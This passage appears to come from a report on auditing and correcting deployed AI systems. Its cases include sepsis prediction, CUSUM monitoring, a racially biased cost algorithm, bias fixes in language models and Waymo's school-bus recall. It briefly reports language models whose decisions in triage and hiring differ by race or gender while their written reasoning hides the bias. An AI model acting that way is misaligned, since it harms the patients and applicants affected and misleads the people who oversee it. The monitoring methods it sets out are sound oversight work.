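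University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap mainly to the reference standard. Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the start of sepsis from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on that standard by recognising patients staff already suspect have sepsis. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a definition of little clinical value. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of the model have since produced AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

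Epic released a redesigned version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using data from their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The new version performed better, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. However, the score threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 to 37 between health systems, so a threshold that works well at one hospital may work poorly at another. At those thresholds, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis.

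Even the 60% figure overstates the share of sepsis cases the model caught, because the Michigan study excluded the 30% that began in the first hour, before the blood count the model requires was available. With those cases included, the model caught at most about 42%. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the original version.

### Sending a random sample for review

Overrides and complaints depend on someone noticing an error, which is unlikely when a system wrongly reports that nothing is the matter. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* therefore suggests that radiologists re-read a random selection of the X-rays that an AI has called normal.

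Suppose an AI calls 1,000 X-rays a week normal and is wrong about 20 of them. If radiologists re-read a random 100 each week, they will find about two of the errors. That is too few to measure the error rate precisely, because two errors in 100 are compatible with a rate anywhere from 0.2% to 7%. After ten weeks, they will have found about 20 errors in 1,000 re-read X-rays, which narrows the range to between 1.2% and 3.1%.

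Reviewers should judge each case before seeing the AI's answer. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a study in which wrong AI suggestions roughly halved experienced radiologists' accuracy on mammograms. A hospital can also review extra high-risk cases, but it should count them separately so they don't distort the overall rate. The review should include cases where the AI and the doctor agreed, since both may have made the same mistake.

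### The cumulative sum chart

The hospital then needs a rule for deciding when errors have become too common. The cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which Page described in 1954, updates a score after every checked case.

Suppose an error rate of 5% is acceptable but 10% is not. An error is twice as likely at the higher rate, so it adds the natural logarithm of 2. A correct decision is slightly less likely at the higher rate, so it subtracts a little:

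error: log(0.10/0.05) = +0.693

correct decision: log(0.90/0.95) = −0.054

The score starts at zero and never goes below it. Otherwise, a long run of good decisions would build up a negative score that could hide a later decline. An alarm goes off when the score reaches a preset threshold, here 3.

| Checked cases | Result | Score afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Correct | 0 |
| 5 | Error | 0.693 |
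| 6–11 | Correct | 0.369 |
| 12 | Error | 1.062 |
| 13 | Error | 1.755 |
| 14–18 | Correct | 1.485 |
| 19 | Error | 2.178 |
| 20–23 | Correct | 1.962 |
| 24 | Error | 2.655 |
| 25–26 | Correct | 2.547 |
| 27 | Error | 3.240 (alarm) |

The system made six errors in 27 cases, whereas a 5% error rate would produce one or two. A hospital that waited until it had 100 cases to calculate the error rate would have found the problem much later.

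A lower alarm height detects deterioration sooner but causes more false alarms. For these weights, the approximate averages are as follows.

| Alarm height | Cases until a false alarm, if the error rate is still 5% | Cases until an alarm, if the error rate is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 370 | 66 |
| 3 | 1,270 | 111 |
| 4 | 3,800 | 160 |

If reviewers check ten cases a day and the height is 3, a false alarm occurs about every four months, and a doubling of the error rate takes an average of 11 days to detect. Raising the height to 4 makes false alarms a third as frequent and delays detection by only about five more days. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends separate thresholds for warning and stopping, so a hospital could investigate at 2 and consider suspending the system at 4.

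To set the alarm threshold, Hubig and colleagues simulate many periods of acceptable performance and record the highest score in each. They then choose a threshold that only a set share of these periods, such as 5%, would cross. They found that the charts rarely detected a real decline within a year at hospitals with only about seven relevant cases.

Deterioration also takes longer to detect when errors are rare. *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring* (Sibanda and Sibanda, 2007) applied the chart to past records of babies in poor condition five minutes after birth at an English hospital. Among babies of women giving birth for the first time, the normal rate was 0.6%. Detecting a 50% rise in the odds took an average of 710 births with an alarm height of 1, and 1,300 with a height of 1.5. Sibanda and Sibanda advise checking the data first when an alarm goes off, because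 a recording error can look like a decline in care.

A simple chart may raise an alarm when harder cases start to arrive, even though the system is no worse. In *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*, Cordier, Prieur and colleagues (2024) monitored 45 French surgeons with a version that adjusts for each patient's risk. With their formula, a chart designed to detect a doubling of the odds of error adds 0.644 for an error on a case with a 5% expected error rate, but only 0.431 if the expected rate is 30%.

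When another AI model checks the cases, that grader can drift too. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe an audit of three systems that write doctors' notes, in which changing only the grader's instructions raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. They propose running a CUSUM on disagreements between the grader and clinicians in random audits. An alarm could mean that the grader, the system or the cases had changed, so someone would still have to find out which.

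### When acting on a prediction changes the outcome

Confirmed outcomes can make a successful model look like a failure, even though they seem the most trustworthy signal. Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients, and 30% of those flagged would die without extra treatment. Doctors treat all 100, which halves their risk to 15%.

| | Without extra treatment | With extra treatment |
|---|---|---|
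| Deaths among 100 flagged patients | 30 | 15 |
| Deaths among 900 other patients | 18 | 18 |
| Share of flagged patients who die | 30% | 15% |
| Share of deaths that the model flagged | 62.5% | 45% |

The model is as good as before and has helped save 15 people, yet its record is much worse. If the hospital responded by halving the predicted risks, doctors might stop treating the patients who benefit most.

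*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) measured this effect in simulations. When a model's alerts raised the share of patients treated by 16 percentage points, its recorded sensitivity was off by about 40% of the true value, and the share of alerts that appeared correct was off by about 65%.

One solution is to withhold the predictions for a random group of patients, but this may be unethical once doctors rely on them. Ansari and colleagues instead estimate how many bad outcomes the extra treatment prevented and add them back. In the example, adding 15 prevented deaths to the 33 recorded ones gives the correct sensitivity of 1 − 18/48, or 62.5%. But the method requires a good estimate of how well the treatment works. If the hospital thought treatment prevented only a third of deaths, it would add back 7.5 and calculate a sensitivity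 of 56%.

The death rate among unflagged patients, 2% in the example, needs no correction if the model affects treatment only through its alerts. That assumption would fail if doctors were reassured by the absence of an alert and treated those patients less.

Acting on a prediction can also make a model look better than it is. In the 2026 sepsis study, a patient counted as having sepsis only if staff had ordered a culture and given antibiotics, among other criteria. An alert could prompt staff to do both, which would make the alert more likely to count as correct. The recorded sepsis rate didn't change noticeably after the new version came into use, which suggests this effect was small.

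### Why incident counts cannot rank systems

Incident reports can reveal a kind of failure that nobody thought to look for. But the number of reports is a poor measure of how often a system fails, as *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues using the example of self-driving cars. A crash count means little without the miles driven, as the Waymo comparisons showed. The federal crash reports may also be incomplete, unverified or duplicated, and companies differ in how much they know about their own crashes.

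In medicine too, raw counts of incident reports don't show which system is worse. Suppose hospitals file 40 incident reports about system A and 10 about system B. If A has made 2 million decisions and B has made 200,000, the rates are 20 and 50 reports per million decisions, so B looks worse. But if users report only 10% of A's incidents and 50% of B's, the true rates are 200 and 100 incidents per million, and A is worse. B might also handle harder cases, which would change the comparison again.

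California's reports record "disengagements", when a self-driving car under test hands control back to a person or the person takes over. A low rate may also reflect easy roads, because companies choose their own routes and testing strategies. Lin and colleagues recommend deciding before deployment what claim the data must support, because it may be impossible to reconstruct the number and type of decisions later. Usually only the operator has this information, and the operator has an interest in the result, so outsiders need enough access to check the calculation.

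A hospital should also be careful when its own incident count falls, because staff may be using the system less or may have stopped reporting its errors.

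## Finding the cause and choosing a correction

An audit or an altered-case test can reveal a type of error, but the right correction depends on the cause. Suppose doctors using a system miss 20% of heart attacks in women and 10% in men. The system may have learned from records in which doctors had already overlooked women's heart attacks, or from too few women. It may understate women's risk. Or its alarms may be right, but doctors may dismiss more of those about women. More data on women would help if the system had learned from too few of them, but not if doctors were dismissing correct alarms.

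| Cause | Sign | Correction | Main side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong target | Predictions match the recorded outcome but not the real need | New target | Weaker predictions of the old outcome |
| Thin data on some cases | A group's errors shrink as training includes more of its cases | More data, or more weight on existing cases | Delay and expense, or noisier predictions |
| Badly placed threshold | Good ranking, but too many misses or false alarms | New threshold | More of the other error |
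| Poor calibration | Stated risks differ from observed rates | Recalibration | A change in how many people the system flags |
| Missing information | Experts who see only the system's inputs make the same errors | New inputs, or handing uncertain cases to a person | Extra work and waiting |
| Habit learned in training | Decisions change in an altered-case test | New instructions, further training or internal changes | New errors elsewhere |
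| Misuse by people | Right advice, wrong decision | Training, redesign or limits on overrides | Loss of useful human judgement |

An investigator should check the target first, because the other checks depend on it. If the recorded outcome is a poor measure of need, a model can be accurate and well calibrated for every group and still choose the wrong patients.

### The health-cost algorithm

This happened with an algorithm that American hospitals used to choose patients for programmes offering extra nursing and appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined its use at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically put forward patients with scores in the top 3% and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

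The researchers had data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, and compared the health of the two groups at each score. At the cut-off for the top 3%, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic illnesses on average and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

The developers wanted to predict patients' need for care, but trained the algorithm to predict their medical spending in the following year. It predicted spending well for both Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients had costs of $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But among patients with the same number of illnesses, Black patients' costs were $1,801 lower per year, probably because of obstacles such as poor transport, distrust and doctors' biases. Accurate predictions of spending therefore understated Black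 patients' need for care. Removing race could not correct this fault, because the algorithm didn't use race as an input.

Obermeyer and colleagues tested other targets by training three new models in the same way, each to predict a different outcome. The table shows what share of all costs and illnesses each model's top 3% of patients accounted for.

| Target | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Active chronic illnesses | Black patients in the top 3% |
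|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of total costs nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group. The new group accounted for less of the total spending, but this loss mattered little because the group accounted for almost as much of the avoidable spending, which is what such programmes can reduce.

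The paper's best-known figure is larger, a rise in the Black share from 17.7% to 46.5%. It comes from a simulation that replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it. The simulation used the illnesses that patients turned out to have, data no model would have in advance, so 46.5% is probably more than any correction could achieve.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and counted 48,772 more active chronic illnesses among Black patients than among white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then tried a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. This figure may overstate the improvement, because the new target included health, which the test measured by counting illnesses. Recorded illnesses are also an imperfect measure of need, since a patient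 who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses.

The doctors who made the final choice did little to correct the original scores. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme. It would have been 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among people with similar scores, and 29.2% if it had chosen the patients with the worst predicted health.

Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) identifies the product as Impact Pro, which UnitedHealth Group sold through its subsidiary Optum. New York regulators told the company to show that the algorithm did not discriminate or stop using it. UnitedHealth replied that the model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". The reply was correct, but designing the model to predict cost was the fault.

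The researchers hoped that a future version would include the correction. More than four years later, Obermeyer (2024), in *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, told a US Senate committee that many of the biased algorithms the team had studied were still in use. The testimony doesn't name them, so Impact Pro may or may not be among them. Obermeyer recommended that public health programmes make developers state exactly what a tool predicts, and test its accuracy on independent data, overall and by group. Buyers can do this without knowing how the tool works internally.

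A hospital may not need a huge dataset to find a bad target. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* compares the same three targets using the AEquity method and the records of only 1,024 patients, 3% of those available. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* also analyses the case and emphasises that the inputs matter too. For example, patients who live far from a clinic may spend less because they get less care. Adding distance to the inputs would then improve predictions of spending but make the model worse at finding sick people.

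### Too few cases of one kind

Even with a good target, a model may do badly on people who are rare in its training data. *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models* gives the example of the Framingham heart-risk score, which worked well for white people of European descent but overestimated risk in other populations. The developers of a European score, SCORE2, calibrated it separately for four regions. It still does worse in the Netherlands for people of low socioeconomic status and those of non-Dutch origin, because an adjustment for a whole region can't correct differences within it.

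To check whether a model makes errors on a group because it had too little data, developers can retrain it with half of that group's records removed. If its errors on the group rise sharply, adding more records would probably reduce them. If they hardly change, the cause is probably something else.

Collecting more records from a small group may take years, so developers often give the existing ones more weight. Suppose 500 of 10,000 training records come from such a group, and each counts ten times. Those records will then influence the model much more, but it still has only 500 people from the group to learn from, and will fit their peculiarities more closely. Predictions for everyone else may also become less reliable because, by a standard formula for weighted samples, the 10,000 records are now equivalent to only about 3,500 equally weighted ones.

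### Moving a threshold or recalibrating

A threshold is much easier to change than a model. Suppose 100 of 2,000 patients have a disease, and a hospital lowers the threshold so that the system catches 90 of the 100 cases instead of 70.

| | Old threshold | New threshold | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases caught, of 100 | 70 | 90 | +20 |
| False alarms, among 1,900 others | 190 (10%) | 342 (18%) | +152 |
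| Patients flagged | 260 | 432 | +172 |
| Share of flags that are right | 27% | 21% | −6 points |

The hospital catches 20 more cases but gets 152 more false alarms, or 7.6 for each extra case caught. The change is worthwhile if a miss is more than 7.6 times as bad as a false alarm. Dividing all 342 false alarms by all 90 cases gives only 3.8, which understates how many false alarms the change adds for each extra case.

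Each further increase in detection usually adds more false alarms per extra case caught. If catching 95% of cases raised the false-alarm rate to 30%, the five extra cases would bring 228 more false alarms, or about 46 each. Staff may also stop paying attention to the flags. If the change from 70% to 90% led them to ignore a quarter of all flags, they would act on only about 68 of the 100 cases, fewer than the 70 before.

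Recalibration changes the stated risks instead. If patients whom the system gives a 6% risk turn out to have the disease 12% of the time, developers can convert 6% into 12% and adjust other scores in the same way. This usually doesn't change the ranking of patients, so it can't fix a poor ranking. And if the hospital keeps its threshold at 7%, the system will flag more people, with the same side effects as lowering the threshold. Recalibration also relies on the recorded outcome. The health-cost algorithm already predicted spending about equally well for both races, so recalibrating it against spending would have left the bias in place.

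### Handing uncertain cases to a person

Sometimes the system lacks information it needs, such as how ill a patient looks. Developers can add an input for it, although staff may record it less often for some groups than others. Alternatively, the system can decide only the cases it is confident about and leave the rest to a person.

Suppose an AI is confident about 800 of 1,000 cases and gets 95% of them right, but only 65% of the other 200. Deciding alone, it gets 760 + 130 = 890 right. If doctors decide the 200 uncertain cases instead, the total rises to 910 if they get 75% of them right, but falls to 880 if they get only 60% right.

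Cases that are hard for the AI may be hard for people too, so a hospital should test its doctors on the cases they would receive rather than rely on their accuracy on all patients. It also needs to review some of the cases where the AI is confident, since 40 of those 800 decisions are wrong and no doctor would otherwise see them. If most of the uncertain cases come from one group, such as people who speak another language, that group will wait longer for a decision.

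### Correcting habits in language models

Language models can learn unintended habits in training, such as the lean towards "no". The simplest fix is to change the model's input. In *EQUITRIAGE*, swapping the patient's gender and first name changed five models' urgency ratings in 9.9% to 43.8% of cases, depending on the model. DeepSeek-V3.1 rated the female version as less urgent about twice as often as the reverse. Removing name, age and gender cut the share of Gemini 3 Flash's ratings that changed from 11.7% to 0.5%, while its agreement with human triage fell by only 2.3%.

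The fall to 0.5% is less impressive than it looks because removing those details makes the two versions of a case almost identical. Other clues may remain, such as a drug that mostly women take. A test that swaps only name and gender can't detect bias from such clues, since both versions contain them. Hiding a patient's age or sex can also be dangerous when that information affects the diagnosis.

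Asking the models to reason step by step lowered agreement with human triage for all five models and increased the number of changed ratings for four. By contrast, *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* found fewer significant differences by race and sex with step-by-step reasoning, and no significant loss of accuracy. But noisier answers also produce fewer significant differences, so this is weaker evidence than the much larger triage study. Whether step-by-step reasoning helps probably depends on the task.

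Telling a model not to discriminate can work in a simple test and fail in a realistic one. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, had models including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 decide which job applicants to interview, with four different warnings against bias. The models showed little bias at first. When the researchers added details such as the company's name and culture, or told the models to accept only the top 10%, interview rates differed by race and gender by up to 12%. The models favoured Black over white applicants and women over men, so an employer who assumed the opposite bias and tried to offset it would have widened the gaps. The models' written reasoning didn't reveal the bias.

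Karvonen and Marks then edited the internal activity of several openly available models. They compared a model's activity on texts about Black and white people, and treated the average difference as a direction that represents race. While the model read a CV, they moved its activity along that direction to the midpoint between the two groups' averages. If the averages were 2 and 6, for instance, they would set every applicant to 4. They did the same for gender. The gaps fell below 2.5% in every test and usually below 1%. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by less than 0.5% for two models and by 1% to 3.7% for the Gemma 3 models.

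This is the most encouraging of these results, but an employer can't apply the method to a model whose developer keeps its internals private. The method also suits hiring better than medicine, because race and gender should make no difference to who gets a job, but a patient's sex sometimes should affect a medical decision. Other internal changes have done more damage. In *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), an attempt to stop models from accepting bad arguments with believable conclusions sharply reduced their scores on factual knowledge, a loss that would be hard to accept in a medical system.

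Further training can make a model's decisions more consistent without removing a bias. In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, the small model Qwen2.5-7B changed 15.5% of its decisions when patients' demographic details changed, but only 3.5% after further training. However, changes towards less urgent care exceeded changes towards more urgent care by 1.7 percentage points before the training and 2.0 points after it. For details about income and living conditions, that gap fell from 7.3 points to 1.8, so the training seems to have reduced bias as well as noise in those cases.

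Training against one bias can also increase another. In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) trained three small models on 3,847 questions about gender, rewarding the right answer over a wrong one. One question describes parents choosing between a male and a female teacher and asks who is good with preschool children. Without further facts, the right answer is that nobody can tell. After the training, overall accuracy rose for every kind of bias tested, mostly because of gains on questions that had a definite answer. But all three models became significantly less accurate on questions about physical appearance that lacked the facts needed to answer them. The models may simply have become more likely to pick a person, which is a mistake when the facts are missing.

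Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, found that bias mitigation had side effects more often than benefits in 160 experiments on ten small models. A combined score for coherent language and lack of stereotypes improved significantly for the targeted bias in only 20.6% of experiments, and worsened significantly in 31.5% of checks on other biases.

| Technique | Runs in which the model chose fewer stereotypes |
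|---|---|
| Editing the model's weights | 72.5% |
| Instructions against bias | 45.0% |
| Removing a bias direction in five layers | 42.5% |
| Removing a bias direction in one layer | 35.0% |

A technique that only shifted the results at random would succeed about half the time, so only weight editing did better than chance. Its training examples came from the same test, which probably helped. Removing a direction completely may also be too crude. Karvonen and Marks found that it left some models unable to give valid answers, so they chose the midpoint instead.

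Researchers also disagree about whether a model should notice race at all. According to Paraschou and colleagues, *Aligned but Blind* (2025) found that a version of Llama 3 with safety training often overlooked race when a question was ambiguous, and so probably failed to apply its safeguards. Karvonen and Marks reduced bias by making race harder for a model to use. Both can be right, because a model should ignore race when screening CVs but needs to notice it to recognise a racial stereotype. Most models in these experiments are small or old, so the size of the effects may differ in current systems. Even so, anyone who corrects one bias should test for others before using the corrected model.

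### Making groups equal

A developer can remove a gap between groups by helping one or by harming the other. Suppose 500 men and 500 women have heart attacks, and the system misses 50 of the men's and 100 of the women's. If the developer lowers the threshold for women, the system could catch 50 more of their heart attacks. Raising the threshold for men until the system misses 100 of theirs would also make the groups equal, but 50 more men would go untreated and no woman would benefit.

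*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) calls this levelling down, and warns that common methods can produce it automatically. These methods require equal detection rates across groups and otherwise maximise accuracy. Because accuracy counts a missed case and a false alarm equally, they may miss more men if that avoids enough false alarms. Developers can prevent this by setting a minimum detection rate for every group and weighting each kind of error by a realistic estimate of its harm. Taking something from one group isn't levelling down if someone else benefits as a result. For example, when a care programme has a fixed number of places, giving one to a sicker Black patient means that a healthier white patient loses it.

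Using different thresholds for different groups raises a legal problem. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to use different cut-off scores by race or sex in employment tests. An employer with a single cut-off may still have to defend it in court if it excludes far more applicants of one race. The employer can look for a better test, but can't fix the old one with separate cut-offs. Courts have allowed some use of group membership outside employment. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected a due-process objection to the use of sex in COMPAS, on the grounds that including sex made the scores more accurate.

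Separate thresholds can treat patients with equal risk equally. If women with a score of 5% are as likely to have a heart attack as men with a score of 7%, a hospital that uses a single threshold of 7% will send home women whose risk is as high as that of men it admits. But separate thresholds also treat two people with the same score differently because of their group, and the evidence for the adjustment may be wrong.

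A mistaken adjustment can do serious harm. The Markup's *Is the patient Black?* (2025) reports that a race-based calculation of kidney function delayed Black patients' access to transplants for years. A widely used formula from 2009 multiplied Black patients' estimated kidney function by 1.159. A patient with an unadjusted result of 18 therefore got 20.9, which was too high to start building up waiting time because the limit was 20. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) reports that more and more specialties and institutions are giving up such tools. Where possible, it is better to measure whatever the group label stands for, because a single threshold may then work for everyone.

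### Correcting the human side

If the advice is good but the decisions are not, the people making them may need correction. In the mid-Atlantic bail study, Angelova and colleagues found suggestive evidence that the judges who improved on the algorithm made more use of relevant private information and overreacted less to highly salient events. A court could try to teach both habits. But judges can see their mistakes only when a release goes badly, so feedback based on those mistakes would teach them to jail more people. A court would do better to show judges how their results compare with the algorithm's at the same release rate. The study didn't test any training, so it's unclear whether the less accurate judges would improve with it.

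A court could also limit overrides. Suppose a judge makes 100 overrides, of which 40 improve the decision and 60 make it worse. Banning overrides would prevent the 60 bad ones but also lose the 40 good ones, for a net gain of 20 good decisions. If each override instead needed the consent of a second judge, who approved 70% of the good ones and 40% of the bad ones, 28 good and 24 bad overrides would remain, which is slightly better than a ban. If the second judge couldn't tell good overrides from bad ones, a ban would be better.

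### Narrower use and withdrawal

When no correction works well enough, a hospital can restrict the system to the patients it handles well, or stop using it. Either choice returns some patients to the hospital's earlier way of making decisions, which may be worse even for the group the AI serves least well.

Withdrawing a system is clearly right when it does more harm than the available alternative, or when its decisions are too erratic to trust. In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, one version of the medical model MedGemma changed its decision in about three-quarters of cases when patients' demographic details changed. A hospital that found this in its own tests should keep the model out of triage rather than try to fix it with a new instruction.

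## Releasing a correction and checking that it worked

A correction is a change to a working system, so it may leave the fault in place, or remove it and create a new one. A hospital or carmaker can reduce both risks by following the same steps each time:

1. Write down the fault, its suspected cause and the result that would count as success.
2. Test the correction on fresh cases of the faulty kind.
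3. Rerun every earlier test to see whether anything has become worse.
4. Run the new version in shadow on live cases.
5. Release it to a few users or vehicles first, then to more.
6. Keep the old version ready in case the new one does harm.
7. After release, measure the fault again in the way that revealed it.

If a system misses 20% of heart attacks in women, the team might aim to bring that rate below 12% without raising the false alarm rate by more than three percentage points or any other group's miss rate by more than two. The team should set these limits before testing, because almost any result can look like a success to people who choose the limits afterwards.

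The test cases must be new because developers usually adjust a correction until it works on the cases that revealed the fault. A fault can also seem to shrink without any correction, since people tend to notice it when errors happen to be unusually frequent. Suppose a system misses 15% of heart attacks in older women in the long run, and a hospital investigates after it misses 15 of 60. The next 60 will include nine misses on average, 40% fewer, even if nobody changes anything. Showing a real fall in the miss rate from 20% to 10% takes about 200 confirmed heart attacks before the correction and another 200 after it.

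### Catching new faults

A regression test repeats past cases after a change to a system. Suppose a hospital runs the old and new versions of a system on the same 1,000 past cases.

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 880 | 12 |
| Old version wrong | 30 | 78 |

The new version raises accuracy from 89.2% to 91%, but it gets 12 cases wrong that the old version got right. If most of the 12 are children with sepsis, the hospital shouldn't release the new version, whatever its overall accuracy. Some of the 12 may be noise, so the hospital should also run the old version twice on the same cases. If the second run gets about ten cases wrong that the first got right, the 12 are probably noise too.

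Every serious error in real use should become a permanent test case, so that a later update can't bring the fault back unnoticed. But developers who see the same cases repeatedly will start to tune the system to them, so someone should hide some of the cases from them.

A staged release catches common problems well but is slow to reveal rare ones. For example, a fleet of driverless cars might meet 200 stopped school buses a day, and a new version might make a dangerous error in one encounter out of 1,000. If 5% of the cars get the new version first, they will meet ten buses a day, and the first error will take 100 days on average to appear, compared with five days if the whole fleet were updated. A few days at 5% would reveal software that keeps freezing, but to find a rare and dangerous error, engineers need to recreate the situation thousands of times in simulation or on a closed course.

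Going back to the old version also brings back the old fault, so it makes sense only if the new fault is worse. The team should decide in advance what would trigger a return to the old version, and practise making the switch. If the hospital changed the alarm threshold along with the model, it has to restore both, because the old model with a threshold meant for the new one could be worse than either version.

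### The Waymo school-bus recall

Drivers in the United States generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out. Waymo's driverless taxis began to break this rule after an ordinary software update. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo wrote and filed with the regulator, NHTSA, the cars already had a feature that keeps them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In the release of 20 August 2025, Waymo changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After that, the software sometimes wrongly calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was in the way, so the car drove on before the bus had switched off its signals.

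Regression tests are meant to catch faults like this one, where a change to one part of a system makes an older part malfunction. Waymo's tests either didn't include the right situation or failed to detect the error. The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and the first known incident happened on 22 September.

In October, Waymo's engineers investigated why its cars were passing stopped buses at a higher rate, and found the cause. NHTSA opened its own investigation on 17 October, after a media report that a Waymo in Atlanta had driven around a bus while children were getting off. The fleet was covering about two million miles a week by then, and NHTSA considered it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

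Waymo's Field Safety Committee decided on 30 October to release a fix outside the normal schedule. The company tested the fix, installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November, and filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. The recall required no further work because every car already had the fix. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company believed its cars now handled these situations better than human drivers.

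The fault first appeared with the August release, so going back to the previous release in October would probably have removed it. Waymo would also have lost any other improvements in the August release, and it doesn't mention this step in its account of the recall.

In a memo of 20 November, the Austin school district in Texas counted five more violations since 5 November and told Waymo that its updates were "clearly not working as intended", according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Those five were weak evidence against the fix, because some cars didn't have it until 17 November. Later violations are stronger evidence. By mid-January 2026, the district had counted 24 violations, the latest on 12 January.

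The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of that incident. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out.

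The November fix dealt with how the software weighs blocking a bus against staying put, so it couldn't have prevented a person from giving a wrong answer. That would take a correction on the human side, such as a clearer video feed or a second assistant who must agree before a car passes a possible school bus. Five human drivers also passed the bus, so this incident doesn't show that the Waymo was worse than the people around it.

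On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a "recall query" into 2,895 Waymo vehicles (International Business Times, *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem*, 2026). Most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. NHTSA will examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026).

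Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March" (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the*, 2026). The query may lead to a new or wider recall, or to no further action, but it is not a finding that the fix failed.

### What evidence would settle it

Most incidents came after the fix, but the incident rate could still have fallen, because the period after the fix was much longer and the fleet was growing. Suppose there were 10 incidents in the nine weeks before the fix, when the cars drove two million miles a week, and 20 in the next 30 school weeks, at four million miles a week, which is roughly Waymo's pace in the first half of 2026. Two-thirds of the incidents would then have come after the fix, although the rate had fallen by 70%, from 0.56 to 0.17 per million miles. Outsiders can't do this calculation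 with the real figures, because Bot Mutiny notes that NHTSA's filing marks the total counts as confidential.

Waymo's reply is useful evidence because, if there were really no citations between April and early November 2026, luck can't be the reason. The 12 citations linked to the original fault came within about seven weeks, or 1.7 a week. At that rate, the roughly 20 school weeks in the later period would have brought about 34.

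But a citation requires a camera or an officer to record the violation and someone to issue a ticket, and either practice may have changed. Citations also miss many violations. NHTSA's summary lists eight citations from the Austin district, which had counted three times as many violations by mid-January. And a clean record since March would be weak evidence that the November 2025 fix worked, because violations continued in January and Waymo may have made other changes since. The regulator and the company could both be right if the first fix was incomplete and later ones worked.

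The most useful evidence would be a count of encounters with stopped school buses, including those that went well. Suppose one encounter in 1,000 went wrong before the fix. By the rule of three, about 3,000 encounters in a row without an error would give 95% confidence that the rate had fallen. If there were one error, it would take about 4,700 encounters. Waymo would need about 30,000 encounters without an error to show that the rate had fallen to less than a tenth of the old one.

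The old error rate is only an estimate. If it came from 12 errors in 12,000 encounters, a test that allows for this uncertainty would need about 3,400 clean encounters instead of 3,000. The imagined fleet that meets 200 stopped buses a day would reach that number in 17 school days, so a company that logs its encounters could tell within weeks whether a fix had worked.

The count would be convincing only if the encounters resembled those that went wrong. Thousands of easy encounters, such as with a bus far ahead in the same lane, would show little about a car that faces a bus across four lanes of traffic and asks a remote assistant for help. NHTSA and Waymo would have to agree on what counts as an encounter before looking at the results. Someone outside Waymo should also compare a random sample of the company's logs with video from the buses, many of which have cameras that film passing cars.

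### Who can stop the system

In its November memo, the Austin district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. Waymo disagreed and kept them running. The district had seen the violations and was responsible for the children, but it had no power to stop the cars.

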